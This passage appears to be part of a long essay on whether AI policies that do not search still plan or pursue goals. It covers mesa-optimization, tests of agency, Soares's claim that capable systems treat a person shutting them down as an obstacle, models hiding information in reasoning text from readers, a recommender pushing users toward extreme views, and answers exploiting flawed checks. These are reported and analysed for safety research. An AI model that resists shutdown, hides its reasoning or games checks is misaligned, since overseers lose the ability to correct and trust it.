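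The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real situation. If the goals mention only what the walker can see, and everything looks the same, she can choose perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would then be a bad strategy. Real advice is usually about actual places, which meets the first condition, but it is often urgent, so slow success does count for less.

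### A world model without a planner

None of these results shows that a policy plans. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the policy uses it for planning or any other particular purpose.

Suppose every corner in the town has signs to all the other corners, with walking times. The nearest destination listed for each exit is the next corner along that street, so someone who copied down all the signs could draw the street map. The signs therefore contain a world model, but a visitor can follow them without comparing routes. Forward-backward representations are close to a learned version of these signs, since F and B together predict where each policy will lead.

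The theorem is also less surprising than it first appears, because choosing between clapping and whistling amounts to answering the predictive question "Will the gate probably open more than 25 times?" An agent that answers enough questions like this correctly must have information about the probabilities. Cifuentes similarly notes that the agent has to reason only about its first choice and can then move at random. The ordinary goals people bring to an adviser may reveal less of this information, and an adviser could be very useful without handling these odd bets well.

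Applying the procedure to a real adviser would be difficult too. The experiment's small environment has 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, combinations of situation, action and result. With 50 attempts per goal, the researcher needs up to 50 questions for each combination, or about 6 if each question halves the remaining range. That is feasible for 20 situations, but even the town has 2^50 patterns of open and closed streets.

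The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero's policy because the policy has only one goal. It may still contain a world model, but its good moves don't prove this the way good answers about many goals would.

### What it costs to cover many goals

A planner can handle new goals without storing more data. If each of the town's 200 corners has three exits, the map consists of 300 streets and their walking times. A table that gives the first turn from every corner to every destination has about 40,000 entries. It grows to 8 million entries if visitors may name one stop on the way, and to 1.6 billion if they may name two. The planner uses the same 300 walking times for all of these requests, but it has to work out a route for each one. A network can compress the tables a great deal, although it still needs training on enough goals.

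Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that this kind of flexibility is too inefficient to be the normal case. He starts with a design that has a separate world model, planner and reward function, so an engineer can replace any part without affecting the others. A policy trained for one reward lacks this flexibility but needs less computation to act, and it may do very badly under another reward. A network trained only to earn one reward can be even less flexible, because it doesn't have to learn facts irrelevant to that reward. For example, a network trained only to reach the hospital quickly might never learn which streets are shady.

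Millidge thinks a fully flexible system must collect information for an enormous range of possible goals and give up the shortcuts that work for one of them. He therefore expects capable systems to make different trade-offs between flexibility and efficiency. How much efficiency very capable systems must give up for flexibility would help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many specialized ones, but he gives no measurements of this.

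His argument combines two separate tasks, learning how the world works in enough detail for many goals and finding good actions. If Richens and colleagues are right, a policy that serves a sufficiently wide range of goals also has to learn how the world works, so leaving out the planner doesn't avoid the first task. For the second, a policy takes less work overall than planning only for goals that come up often enough to make up for its training.

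Several LessWrong readers commented on the post's title, pointing out that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether a finished system can switch between goals. In the LessWrong version, Millidge separates the two questions and says he means only the second. He also considered replacing "orthogonality" with "well factoredness".

Another reader accepted the argument as an empirical one but drew a less comforting conclusion. If training makes some goals easier to serve than others, a chat model should be easy to direct toward friendly conversation and hard to direct toward gaining power. The reverse should be true of a system trained to win long games. On this view, the goals that are easy to serve will change as developers train more systems to plan over long periods.

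A system can also amortize most of the work and plan when necessary. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a set of notes on Millidge's earlier post, describes such hybrids and compares them to the way people combine quick judgments with deliberate thought. AlphaZero is one such hybrid, since its network guides its search.

The attempt to lose at chess shows how such a hybrid can fail. A network that learned its suggestions and value estimates for one goal can steer the planner away from the best actions for another. A reasoning language model has an advantage because the network that proposes each step has the user's goal in its input. It can suggest losing moves if the user asks for them, as long as it learned in training which moves lose.

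## Whether a policy without search counts as goal-directed

AlphaZero's policy network plays to win, and nobody can tell it to lose. A language model will try to do either. Some people would call both of them goal-directed, while others would say that neither has a goal unless it works out what its actions lead to. Part of this disagreement is about what happens inside the networks, but much of it comes from using different tests. Researchers have used four main kinds:

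- Does the system search internally for actions that serve an objective?
- Does a goal predict what the system does?
- Does the system act differently when its actions have different effects?
- Does it act differently when a result loses its value?

### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who considered possible designs and chose this one.

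Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. Every trained network has a purpose, because training optimized it for something. It has a goal only if it also does its own optimization. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

AlphaZero with search easily meets this definition, since it generates sequences of moves and scores them. The evidence of look-ahead inside chess policy networks doesn't show that they meet it. The Sokoban network comes closer, but nobody has found a stored score for each of its routes, so whether it is an optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

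This test has the advantage that good results alone can't satisfy it, but it is difficult to apply to a trained network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that researchers who look for goals inside a network are probing for objectives that nobody has specified. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push the world in a consistent and unsafe direction. They assume that search is enough to produce such behavior, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

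### Predicting behavior from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based only on a system's behavior. We are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, if doing so helps us predict what it will do. The stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, while Newton's laws predict that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

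Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer considers two explanations of a system's behavior, that it is a device, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs, or that it is an agent, which acts to maximize some function. The observer assigns each explanation a prior probability of one half, then updates with Bayes' rule.

Suppose an observer in the town watches a walker choose among three exits at each corner. If the walker is a device that follows an arrow set at each corner, and each exit is equally likely to be marked, a particular sequence of n turns has a probability of 1/3^n. If the walker is an agent taking the best route to one of 200 equally likely corners, and exactly one destination fits all the turns, the probability is 1/200. If the observer initially considers the two explanations equally likely, the probability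 that the walker is an agent is 12% after three turns and 99.7% after ten. The observer would reach the same conclusion about a visitor who followed the signs to the hospital without knowing where they led.

Orseau and colleagues think there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, even though it only reacts to the position. Describing its mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas its goal is simply to win at Go.

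But an observer can use that short description to predict a move only by working out which moves win, which means doing the planning that the network may have skipped. Orseau and colleagues meet a similar problem in their mathematics. If device explanations are penalized for long computations but agent explanations aren't penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest giving agent explanations a lower starting probability to compensate.

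MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two categories with a score. For a single decision, it is the average of

log π_g(a | s) − log(1/k)

where a is the action that the system takes in situation s, k is the number of available actions, and π_g(a | s) is the probability of that action if the system is pursuing goal g. The researchers don't assume perfect pursuit. They adjust the assumed level of competence until the predictions fit as well as they can. The score is how much better the goal predicts the behavior than a uniform guess does.

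Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because that is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

Success at a harder goal is stronger evidence that a policy is goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small simulated world with a goal area and a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the policies were still optimal, but their goal-directedness scores fell because more of the possible policies would have done well. This is close to premise 1 of the old argument, which relies on good actions being rare.

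The score depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Suppose half of a language model's users ask for the hospital, which is through the north exit, and half ask for the school, which is through the south exit. The model always names the correct exit. If the candidate goals concern only where people end up, none predicts the answers better than chance, and the score is zero. If a goal can also refer to the request, "send people where they asked to go" predicts every answer, and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They also warn against the opposite error of scoring a language model by the text it writes, which would reveal little because any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs.

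Some researchers conclude from such problems that there is no fact to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behavior or mechanisms. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops Dennett's idea mathematically. It holds that we can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and it questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents even in principle.

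This conclusion seems too strong, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people still measure it usefully once they have chosen one. But the question "Is this policy goal-directed?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the goals and the situations.

The situations matter because different goals can predict the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior in those mazes fits both goals equally well. Finding out which it learned requires testing it in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

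### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method in *Agents and Devices* might mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

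In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it chooses left, its chance is 30%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap. The mouse passes the test if it learns about this change from repeated trials and starts choosing left.

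Kenton and colleagues treat a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A thermostat alone does not meet this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But the thermostat and its design process together do meet the test, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies that come from reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt to such a change. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

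An important exception is a change that is part of the input. The network that gives directions in the town receives a list of closed streets, so it can respond to a closed bridge without retraining. It can't respond to a street that has become one-way, because the input has no place for that information. A language model's input can describe almost any change. If a user explains that the heater now cools the room, a competent model should advise turning it on when the room is too hot. A frozen policy can therefore pass this test for changes that its input can describe and its training prepared it to handle.

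### Changing what a result is worth

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to be pursuing the food, but it may only have learned to press whenever it is near the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations as follows:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that didn't depend on pressing.
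2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food that the rats had earned by pressing. They gave a control group an aversion to the other food.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

Experimenters can give a rat an aversion to a food by making the rat sick after it eats that food. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than control rats, which had an aversion to a different food. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

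The control rats also acquired an aversion to some food, so an aversion alone can't explain the effect. It matters that pressing the lever delivered no food, because a rat that received the food could have learned on the spot that pressing now had an unpleasant result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rat needs to know that pressing produces this particular food, and has to use the food's present value to decide whether to press. If the rat had only a link between the lever and the act of pressing, a change in the food's value would not affect how much it pressed.

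In later experiments, rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, which psychologists take as the mark of a habit. Dickinson argued that these habits formed because, during long training, a rat stops experiencing how changes in its pressing affect the amount of food, and not because of the amount of practice itself. Habits also formed after short training when he made the amount of food depend only weakly on pressing. He concluded that the same activity can be a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on how it was trained.

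According to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, experimenters haven't always reproduced the overtraining effect in animals, and the evidence for it in people is much weaker. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. In one experiment, students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks, with either 6 or 99 training trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so it could no longer be shocked. The students who had 99 trials were no more likely than those who had 6 to keep trying to avoid shocks to that wrist.

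Some apparent habits may also be goal-directed actions whose result still has value to the person. In a common version of the test, people eat a snack until they are tired of it and can then press a key to earn more. A person who keeps pressing may want to save the snack for later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) made the unwanted result a loss of money instead. Among their 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habits than one day, and most people adjusted their behavior. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss.

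Psychologists also test whether behavior is goal-directed by changing what an action does, which is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. After the change, people with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice.

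If experimenters change the food's value while the rat is away from the lever, the rat's pressing changes when it returns, without more practice. AlphaZero's policy, like a severely overtrained rat, can't adjust this way. Its input doesn't include the value of winning, so the network has to be retrained before its moves reflect a change in that value.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the tests to three systems with their weights frozen.

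| Test | AlphaZero's policy alone | AlphaZero with search | Instruction-tuned language model told of a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches internally for an objective | Not established | Yes | Not established for an immediate answer; arguably yes if it compares options in a chain of thought |
| A goal predicts its behavior | Yes, winning | Yes, winning, and more accurately | Yes, if the goal can refer to the request |
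| Responds when actions have different effects | No | Partly, if someone updates the rules used in the search | Often, if the prompt describes the change |
| Responds when a result loses its value | No | Partly, if someone changes the scoring rule | Often |

AlphaZero's policy passes only the behavioral test. If we count its training process as part of the system, the system also passes the other three, because training used explicit search and would have produced a different network for different rules or a different goal.

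If AlphaZero's search were given new rules, it would predict legal moves and captures correctly, but the network would still suggest moves and estimate values as if the old rules applied. Similarly, if the goal changed, as in the attempt to lose at chess quickly, the network's suggestions and estimates would still reflect the old goal. So a system can meet the definition of an optimizer and still respond poorly to new rules or a new goal.

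A language model is nearly the opposite case. It often responds to both kinds of change, even when nobody has shown that it searches before giving an immediate answer. This ability has limits, since direct answers almost always failed on the disguised block-stacking problems.

It is also debatable whose goal a prompt changes. The rats lost their own appetite for a food. A prompt changes what the user wants, but not what training rewarded, which was giving answers that people rate highly. A model that switches from the hospital to the school passes the test for those two destinations, but this doesn't show that it would stop giving highly rated answers if high ratings became worthless. Even an instruction to give terrible advice doesn't test this, because a model that obeys may still be doing what training rewarded.

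An adviser needs to respond both to changed effects and to changed value, and these are also separate abilities. A network that takes the closed streets as input but can only direct people to the hospital can adjust when the bridge closes, but not when the visitor would rather go to the school. Forward-backward representations can handle a new set of rewards immediately but can't take account of a closed bridge.

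### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. A judge couldn't distinguish it from an intelligent person, but Block held that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as what they are.

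A visitor could ask Block's machine for the way to the hospital, mention that the bridge has closed, and then ask for the school instead. The table would contain a good reply to each message. The machine would therefore pass the behavioral test and, for any change that someone can put into words, both tests that involve a change. It fails only the requirement for internal search. Looking up an entry shouldn't count as that kind of search, because the machine doesn't score any of the entries against an objective.

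Block explained the machine's impressive conversation by attributing the intelligence to its programmers. This is convincing for his table, because a person has considered every situation the machine can meet and chosen the reply. If the advice about the bridge is good, that person may well have compared the routes.

The explanation works less well for a trained network. The ChessBench network solved nearly all of its test puzzles, although very few had appeared in its training data. In most of the new puzzles, neither a person nor Stockfish had picked the network's move in advance. Training selected the weights, which then produced good moves in new positions. What the network does when it receives a position must explain part of its success, even if it isn't searching.

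A system's origin alone also doesn't determine whether it is goal-directed. Evolution shaped human brains, but when a person plans a trip to the hospital, we say that the person planned it. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet people pursue their own goals and sometimes decide not to have children. Similarly, if a trained network does its own planning, that planning doesn't belong to its trainers.

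Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible, and no one could actually build one. If a visitor had 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, the table for a 20-turn conversation would need 10^60 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system with comparable abilities has to be far more compact, so it must use regularities that hold across many conversations. The comparison to a toaster therefore fits it poorly. But a compact system doesn't have to search. In the bit-flipping puzzle, a small circuit always made the right move without searching.

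### Prediction and risk

The behavioral sense of goal-directedness is usually enough to predict what a policy will do in familiar situations. Someone who leaves a queen undefended against AlphaZero's policy should expect to lose it, because the policy's apparent goal is to win. Studying millions of weights would add very little to this prediction. Dennett's approach is at its best here because it works whether or not the network searches.

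The policy's mistakes are the best reason to examine its internals. Nobody would infer from the goal of winning that a very strong chess network sometimes misses mate in one or rejects a winning sacrifice, or that KataGo will let an amateur surround its stones. Someone who knew about the chess network's learned preference for safe play could predict many of the rejected sacrifices. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score applies only to the situations in which it is measured. They suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from those that merely happened to fit, and that examining the mechanism could have advantages.

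How much risk a policy without search poses is harder to settle. The best argument for focusing on internal search is that search can produce competent behavior in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues fear a system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective differs from the intended one. In the maze with blue doors, a program that searches for red things would find an efficient route to the wrong place. A program with only fixed responses might be more likely to get stuck, which is usually less dangerous. On this view, a policy without search deserves less concern than an equally capable planner.

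The opposing view is that the harm depends on what a system brings about, regardless of how it chooses its actions. For example, the Generals.io policy beat the best human players, apparently without runtime search. A policy rewarded in training for getting around many kinds of obstacles may later get around similar ones without comparing plans.

Training that continues after release can also add to the risk. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that could get more clicks by pushing people toward extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks a user model predicts instead of actual clicks. But if that model is learned from past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions will change the predictions, and training on them will change the recommendations. The system as a whole then adapts to the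 ways in which it can influence people. Someone who inspected only the frozen policy and found no search would miss this adaptation.

The response to changed consequences therefore seems the most relevant to risk. A system is hard to stop if it finds another way to the same result after people block the first one, whether it does so by search or by a learned response. Sensitivity to value has a more ambiguous relation to risk. A policy that accepts new goals is easier to correct but also easier to misuse, while one that ignores them may keep pursuing a result that has become worthless, as the overtrained rats did.

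Internal search still matters because nobody can test every obstacle. A planner with an accurate world model can find a way around an obstacle it has never met, so its success in tests is likely to extend well beyond them. With an amortized policy, testers have to ask whether training included similar obstacles. They could check this for a network trained on a few thousand chess puzzles, but it is very hard to tell which obstacles would be new to a language model trained on a large part of everything people have written.

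## Whether the argument is weakened or the planning is moved

AlphaZero's policy network can pick a strong move without looking ahead because a tree search looked ahead a great deal during training. Defenders of the old argument can therefore reply that amortization moves the planning behind good advice rather than removing it. In the systems described so far, the planning could have moved to the training, the forward pass, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a loop in which the user asks for many answers and picks one.

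This reply may be right and still not restore the whole argument. People concluded from the argument that a good adviser can be given any goal and that it already has the hazards of a planner. Both conclusions are about the system that answers, so they may not follow if the planner is elsewhere or no longer running.

### Planning that ended with training

AlphaZero's developer can give it a new goal, such as losing instead of winning, by retraining it on another 44 million games, but a user who has only the finished network can't. A language model is different because its training covered so many goals that the user can specify one in the prompt, at least if training prepared the model to handle it.

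It is less clear whether the finished network inherits the goal of the process that made it. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, raises the worry that developers may be unable to produce a very capable tool AI without giving it goals at some stage. If they then failed to fully remove those goals, the tool would use people to pursue whatever remained.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner gave the best-known reply to this kind of inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Training uses the reward to change the weights. In the REINFORCE rule, R scales each change, and once training stops, R no longer appears in the computation. A model that earned high ratings for its advice may have learned to check facts, to sound confident or to agree with the user, and none of these is the same as trying to get high ratings. A trained policy therefore need not pursue its reward, but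 it still might, because a network that did try to get high ratings would also do well in training.

### Staying near the training data

Millidge argues in his Conjecture post that the difference between direct and amortized optimization matters for safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, because its search is unrestricted. An amortized system can only generalize from its data, so its behavior in new situations should stay close to its earlier behavior. If dangerous actions have almost no probability in the data, a larger network will model that low probability more accurately, so more computation will make the system safer. The main risk would then be that the system generalizes incorrectly. Millidge also expects diminishing returns from additional data and computation, which would make sudden jumps in ability less likely. He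 thinks amortized systems are "likely much safer overall", and he expects advanced AI to be mostly amortized with some direct optimization, though he is very unsure about that forecast.

A model that only reproduces present-day guesses shouldn't come up with a new way to seize power, but as his example of the textbook from 2100 shows, it won't solve alignment either. Millidge allows for one exception, a model that is good enough to work out the real solution but not yet accurate enough to predict that no text from 2022 would contain it.

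Several commenters objected. One pointed out that any behavior can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. On this view, Millidge mistakes a limit of present-day networks for a limit of amortization. Another doubted his claim that developers could use the regular way networks improve with size to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. Those regularities apply to familiar data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations to measure them.

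A third reader asked where the data would come from. A developer with unlimited computation would use it to generate more experience for the policy to learn from. If the exploration is broad enough, the data will contain whatever a direct optimizer would have found, including unwanted solutions, and removing these could be as hard as restricting the search. Staying near the data doesn't restrict a policy much when the data comes from a strong search. This seems to me the best of the objections, because AlphaZero already works this way.

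Millidge's argument is stronger for a network that learned from a fixed collection of human text, and it is consistent with the chess networks' weaker play in Chess960. But he wrote before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so his argument describes the first stage of a current assistant's training better than the last.

### Whether hard problems select for planning

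Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that very capable systems will remain like signposts. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. The driver who knows the map can plan a route between two places she has never connected, while the other has to learn each trip separately. Training that rewards success on many new problems should therefore favor a world model and a search for plans, in some form.

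Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change to be gradual. A mouse's brain uses more energy than a spider's, so a little extra flexibility must have been worth the extra energy long before evolution produced anything like human planning. They also describe a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp started the routine again, forty times in a row. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this wasp may only have been following a higher-level rule about when to skip a step, since a good enough set of rules looks like planning from the outside.

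In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares had already stated the claim in a form that doesn't depend on the mechanism. He argues that things keep going wrong during long real-world tasks, so a system succeeds only if it returns to the same target after each setback. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He warns that a person trying to shut down such a system is one more obstacle to it. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the same online material for the book, repeats the claim that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things, and again defines wanting by behavior.

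This version of the argument doesn't need premise 3, so policy networks are not counterexamples to it. A policy that had learned a good response to every setback would want things in Soares's sense without ever comparing plans. Soares also agrees with Turner that training toward a target doesn't make a system pursue that target, and he makes the same comparison with evolution as Hubinger and colleagues. But he expects a capable system to pursue some other goal just as stubbornly, and that doesn't follow from Turner's argument.

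Commenters on Soares's post raised a case that applies directly to advisers. In it, someone asks a language model how to reach a goal despite everything that has gone wrong so far, follows the advice, and asks again after the next setback. The person and the model together keep returning to the goal, but the model has no goal between requests. One reply was that we should then treat the two as a single system and ask what that system wants. Another was that a model that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. The two sides seem to agree about how such a model would behave, and the remaining question is whether the next generation of models will keep getting its goals from the prompt.

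The planning benchmarks are stronger evidence for the claim about planning than for the claim about wanting. On Corrêa and colleagues' disguised tasks, which made the problems unfamiliar, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at length and far outperformed GPT-4.1, which answered directly. This suggests that working out a solution at runtime helps with unfamiliar problems. But Gemini worked on each task because someone had asked it to, and nothing went wrong during the tests, so they provide little evidence about whether it would keep pursuing a goal of its own.

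### Planning in the forward pass or in writing

The Sokoban network probably does search internally, but a user can't give it another goal through its input. Researchers redirected it by changing its activations, which requires access to its internals and knowledge of how it stores plans. A person asking for advice wouldn't have either. So even real planning inside the network doesn't let the user swap one goal for another. The hazard is more serious, because such a network could find a way around an obstacle without leaving a record that anyone can read.

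Millidge thought it would be hard to fit a powerful search into a fixed number of layers without recurrence. Commenters found this too confident, since nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. The evidence so far shows fairly limited internal search, and the clearest case is a recurrent network. Both findings are roughly what Millidge would have predicted.

A reasoning model comes much closer to the original picture of a planner. The user's goal is in the prompt, so a single sentence can change it. The model uses that goal both to propose steps and to judge them, and its reasoning can reach plans that no trainer saw or rated. If the request leaves out something the user cares about, the plan may leave it out too.

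Developers can at least read the reasoning. Millidge pointed out that a model could spread a search across many forward passes by hiding information in the words it writes. He thought this would be difficult to learn in ordinary text prediction, but a scratchpad is meant to carry information from one pass to the next. Reading the reasoning is a good safeguard only as long as the text contains the considerations that decide the answer.

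A commenter asked how to classify a model that solves a problem by writing a program. If a model with access to a computer writes a route planner and runs it, the search happens in the program rather than in the network or the written reasoning. The model can write a standard textbook search algorithm without being good at searching itself, and the resulting planner accepts any destination.

### Planning by the user

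Suppose a model's advice on some problem works one time in twenty. A user who asks 100 times and can always recognize an answer that works will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. This is runtime search, and the user's check determines its goal. With a different check, the user could search the same 100 answers for ones that serve a different goal, provided that some do.

This method, called best-of-N, is unlikely to find answers that the model almost never gives. N attempts raise the chance of getting any particular answer by at most a factor of N. If the model gives an answer once in a million attempts, only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 attempts will contain it.

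A common measure of how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the selected answers y, where p(y) is the model's own probability for an answer and q(y) is the probability after selection. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula above comes from ranking all of the model's possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of N has a density of N·u^(N−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The limit for 100 answers is 3.62 nats, and doubling the number of answers adds only about 0.69. The check in the example distinguishes only between success and failure, so the divergence is lower, at 2.94 nats. Working answers become about 20 times as probable,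 and failures almost disappear.

For a single question, then, the user's search stays fairly close to the policy, much as Millidge would expect. But the divergence can add up over a long plan. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in twenty, it will produce the whole plan correctly about once in ten trillion attempts. A user who can check every step and picks from 100 suggestions each time will complete the plan 94% of the time. If she can check only the finished plan, 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail. The loop therefore gets most of its power from the user's ability to tell whether a partial plan is on the right track. AlphaZero's value estimate plays the same role in its search.

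In practice, checks make mistakes. The table shows the user's chance of getting a working answer under three kinds of check. The check in the middle column accepts every working answer but also 5% of the failures, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. In the last column, one answer in 1,000 is a failure that the check ranks above everything else, perhaps because that answer is unusually persuasive.

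| Answers sampled | Perfect check | Accepts 5% of failures | Fooled by one answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 44.7% | 62.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 51.3% | 89.9% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 51.3% | 36.8% |

If the check makes random mistakes, asking for more answers eventually stops helping, because about half of the accepted answers will still be failures. For 95% of accepted answers to succeed, the check would have to accept fewer than about 0.3% of failures. If a few answers exploit a weakness in the check, asking for more makes things worse, since a larger batch is more likely to contain one of them. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the user is selecting strongly on a flawed score.

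Developers can also do this selection during training. A commenter on Millidge's post noted that reinforcement learning with a reward model amortizes best-of-N, because the network learns to give high-scoring answers on the first attempt. The reward model then replaces the user's check, and training builds the reward model's mistakes into the policy.

### Moving the planning out on purpose

Yoshua Bengio wants to keep planning out of the network. He and his colleagues describe a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The network only estimates how probable a statement is, given a question and its context. People, or ordinary code that people can inspect, make any choices that depend on the estimate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the principle in *The Scientist AI* (2026) as separating understanding from preferences about how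 the world unfolds.

Two features of the training serve this purpose. First, the data records most sentences as claims that someone made, so "the bridge is safe" becomes "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the network has to infer whether the claim is true. The researchers hope that the network will then treat goals expressed in the text as facts about the writers instead of adopting them. Second, the training never uses the effects of the network's answers. Developers fix the dataset in advance, and they don't choose between versions of the network based on what happened after release.

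Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that prediction stays so detached. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, also from their book's online material, argues that a network would have to steer its own attention toward the relevant parts of a hard prediction problem. It also argues that acting on the world is often the best way to predict it, as when a scientist runs an experiment. A fixed dataset is a reasonable answer to the second point, because nothing the network does after release can improve its score on data that developers have already collected. The network could still steer its own attention, but that is very different from steering people.

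The 2025 paper discusses several ways in which agency could come back:

- Some predictions make themselves true. If a trusted forecast of a bank's failure would cause a run on the bank, and a forecast of its survival would prevent one, both are correct, and the network in effect chooses between them.
- A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and carry out the answers.
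- A request for an action plan could bring back the hazards of planning even without a reward. Picking plans that are likely to achieve a goal resembles maximizing a reward, and the plans may exploit gaps in the safety rules.

Bengio and his colleagues therefore accept that users could supply almost any goal. Their defense is a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer if the predicted probability of harm is too high. The hazard they hope to eliminate comes from the network's own goals.

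Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove that this hazard is small. They call a network dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a particular harm above a set limit. Under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most

C × R

R and C are defined over groups of networks that have about the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share in any group.

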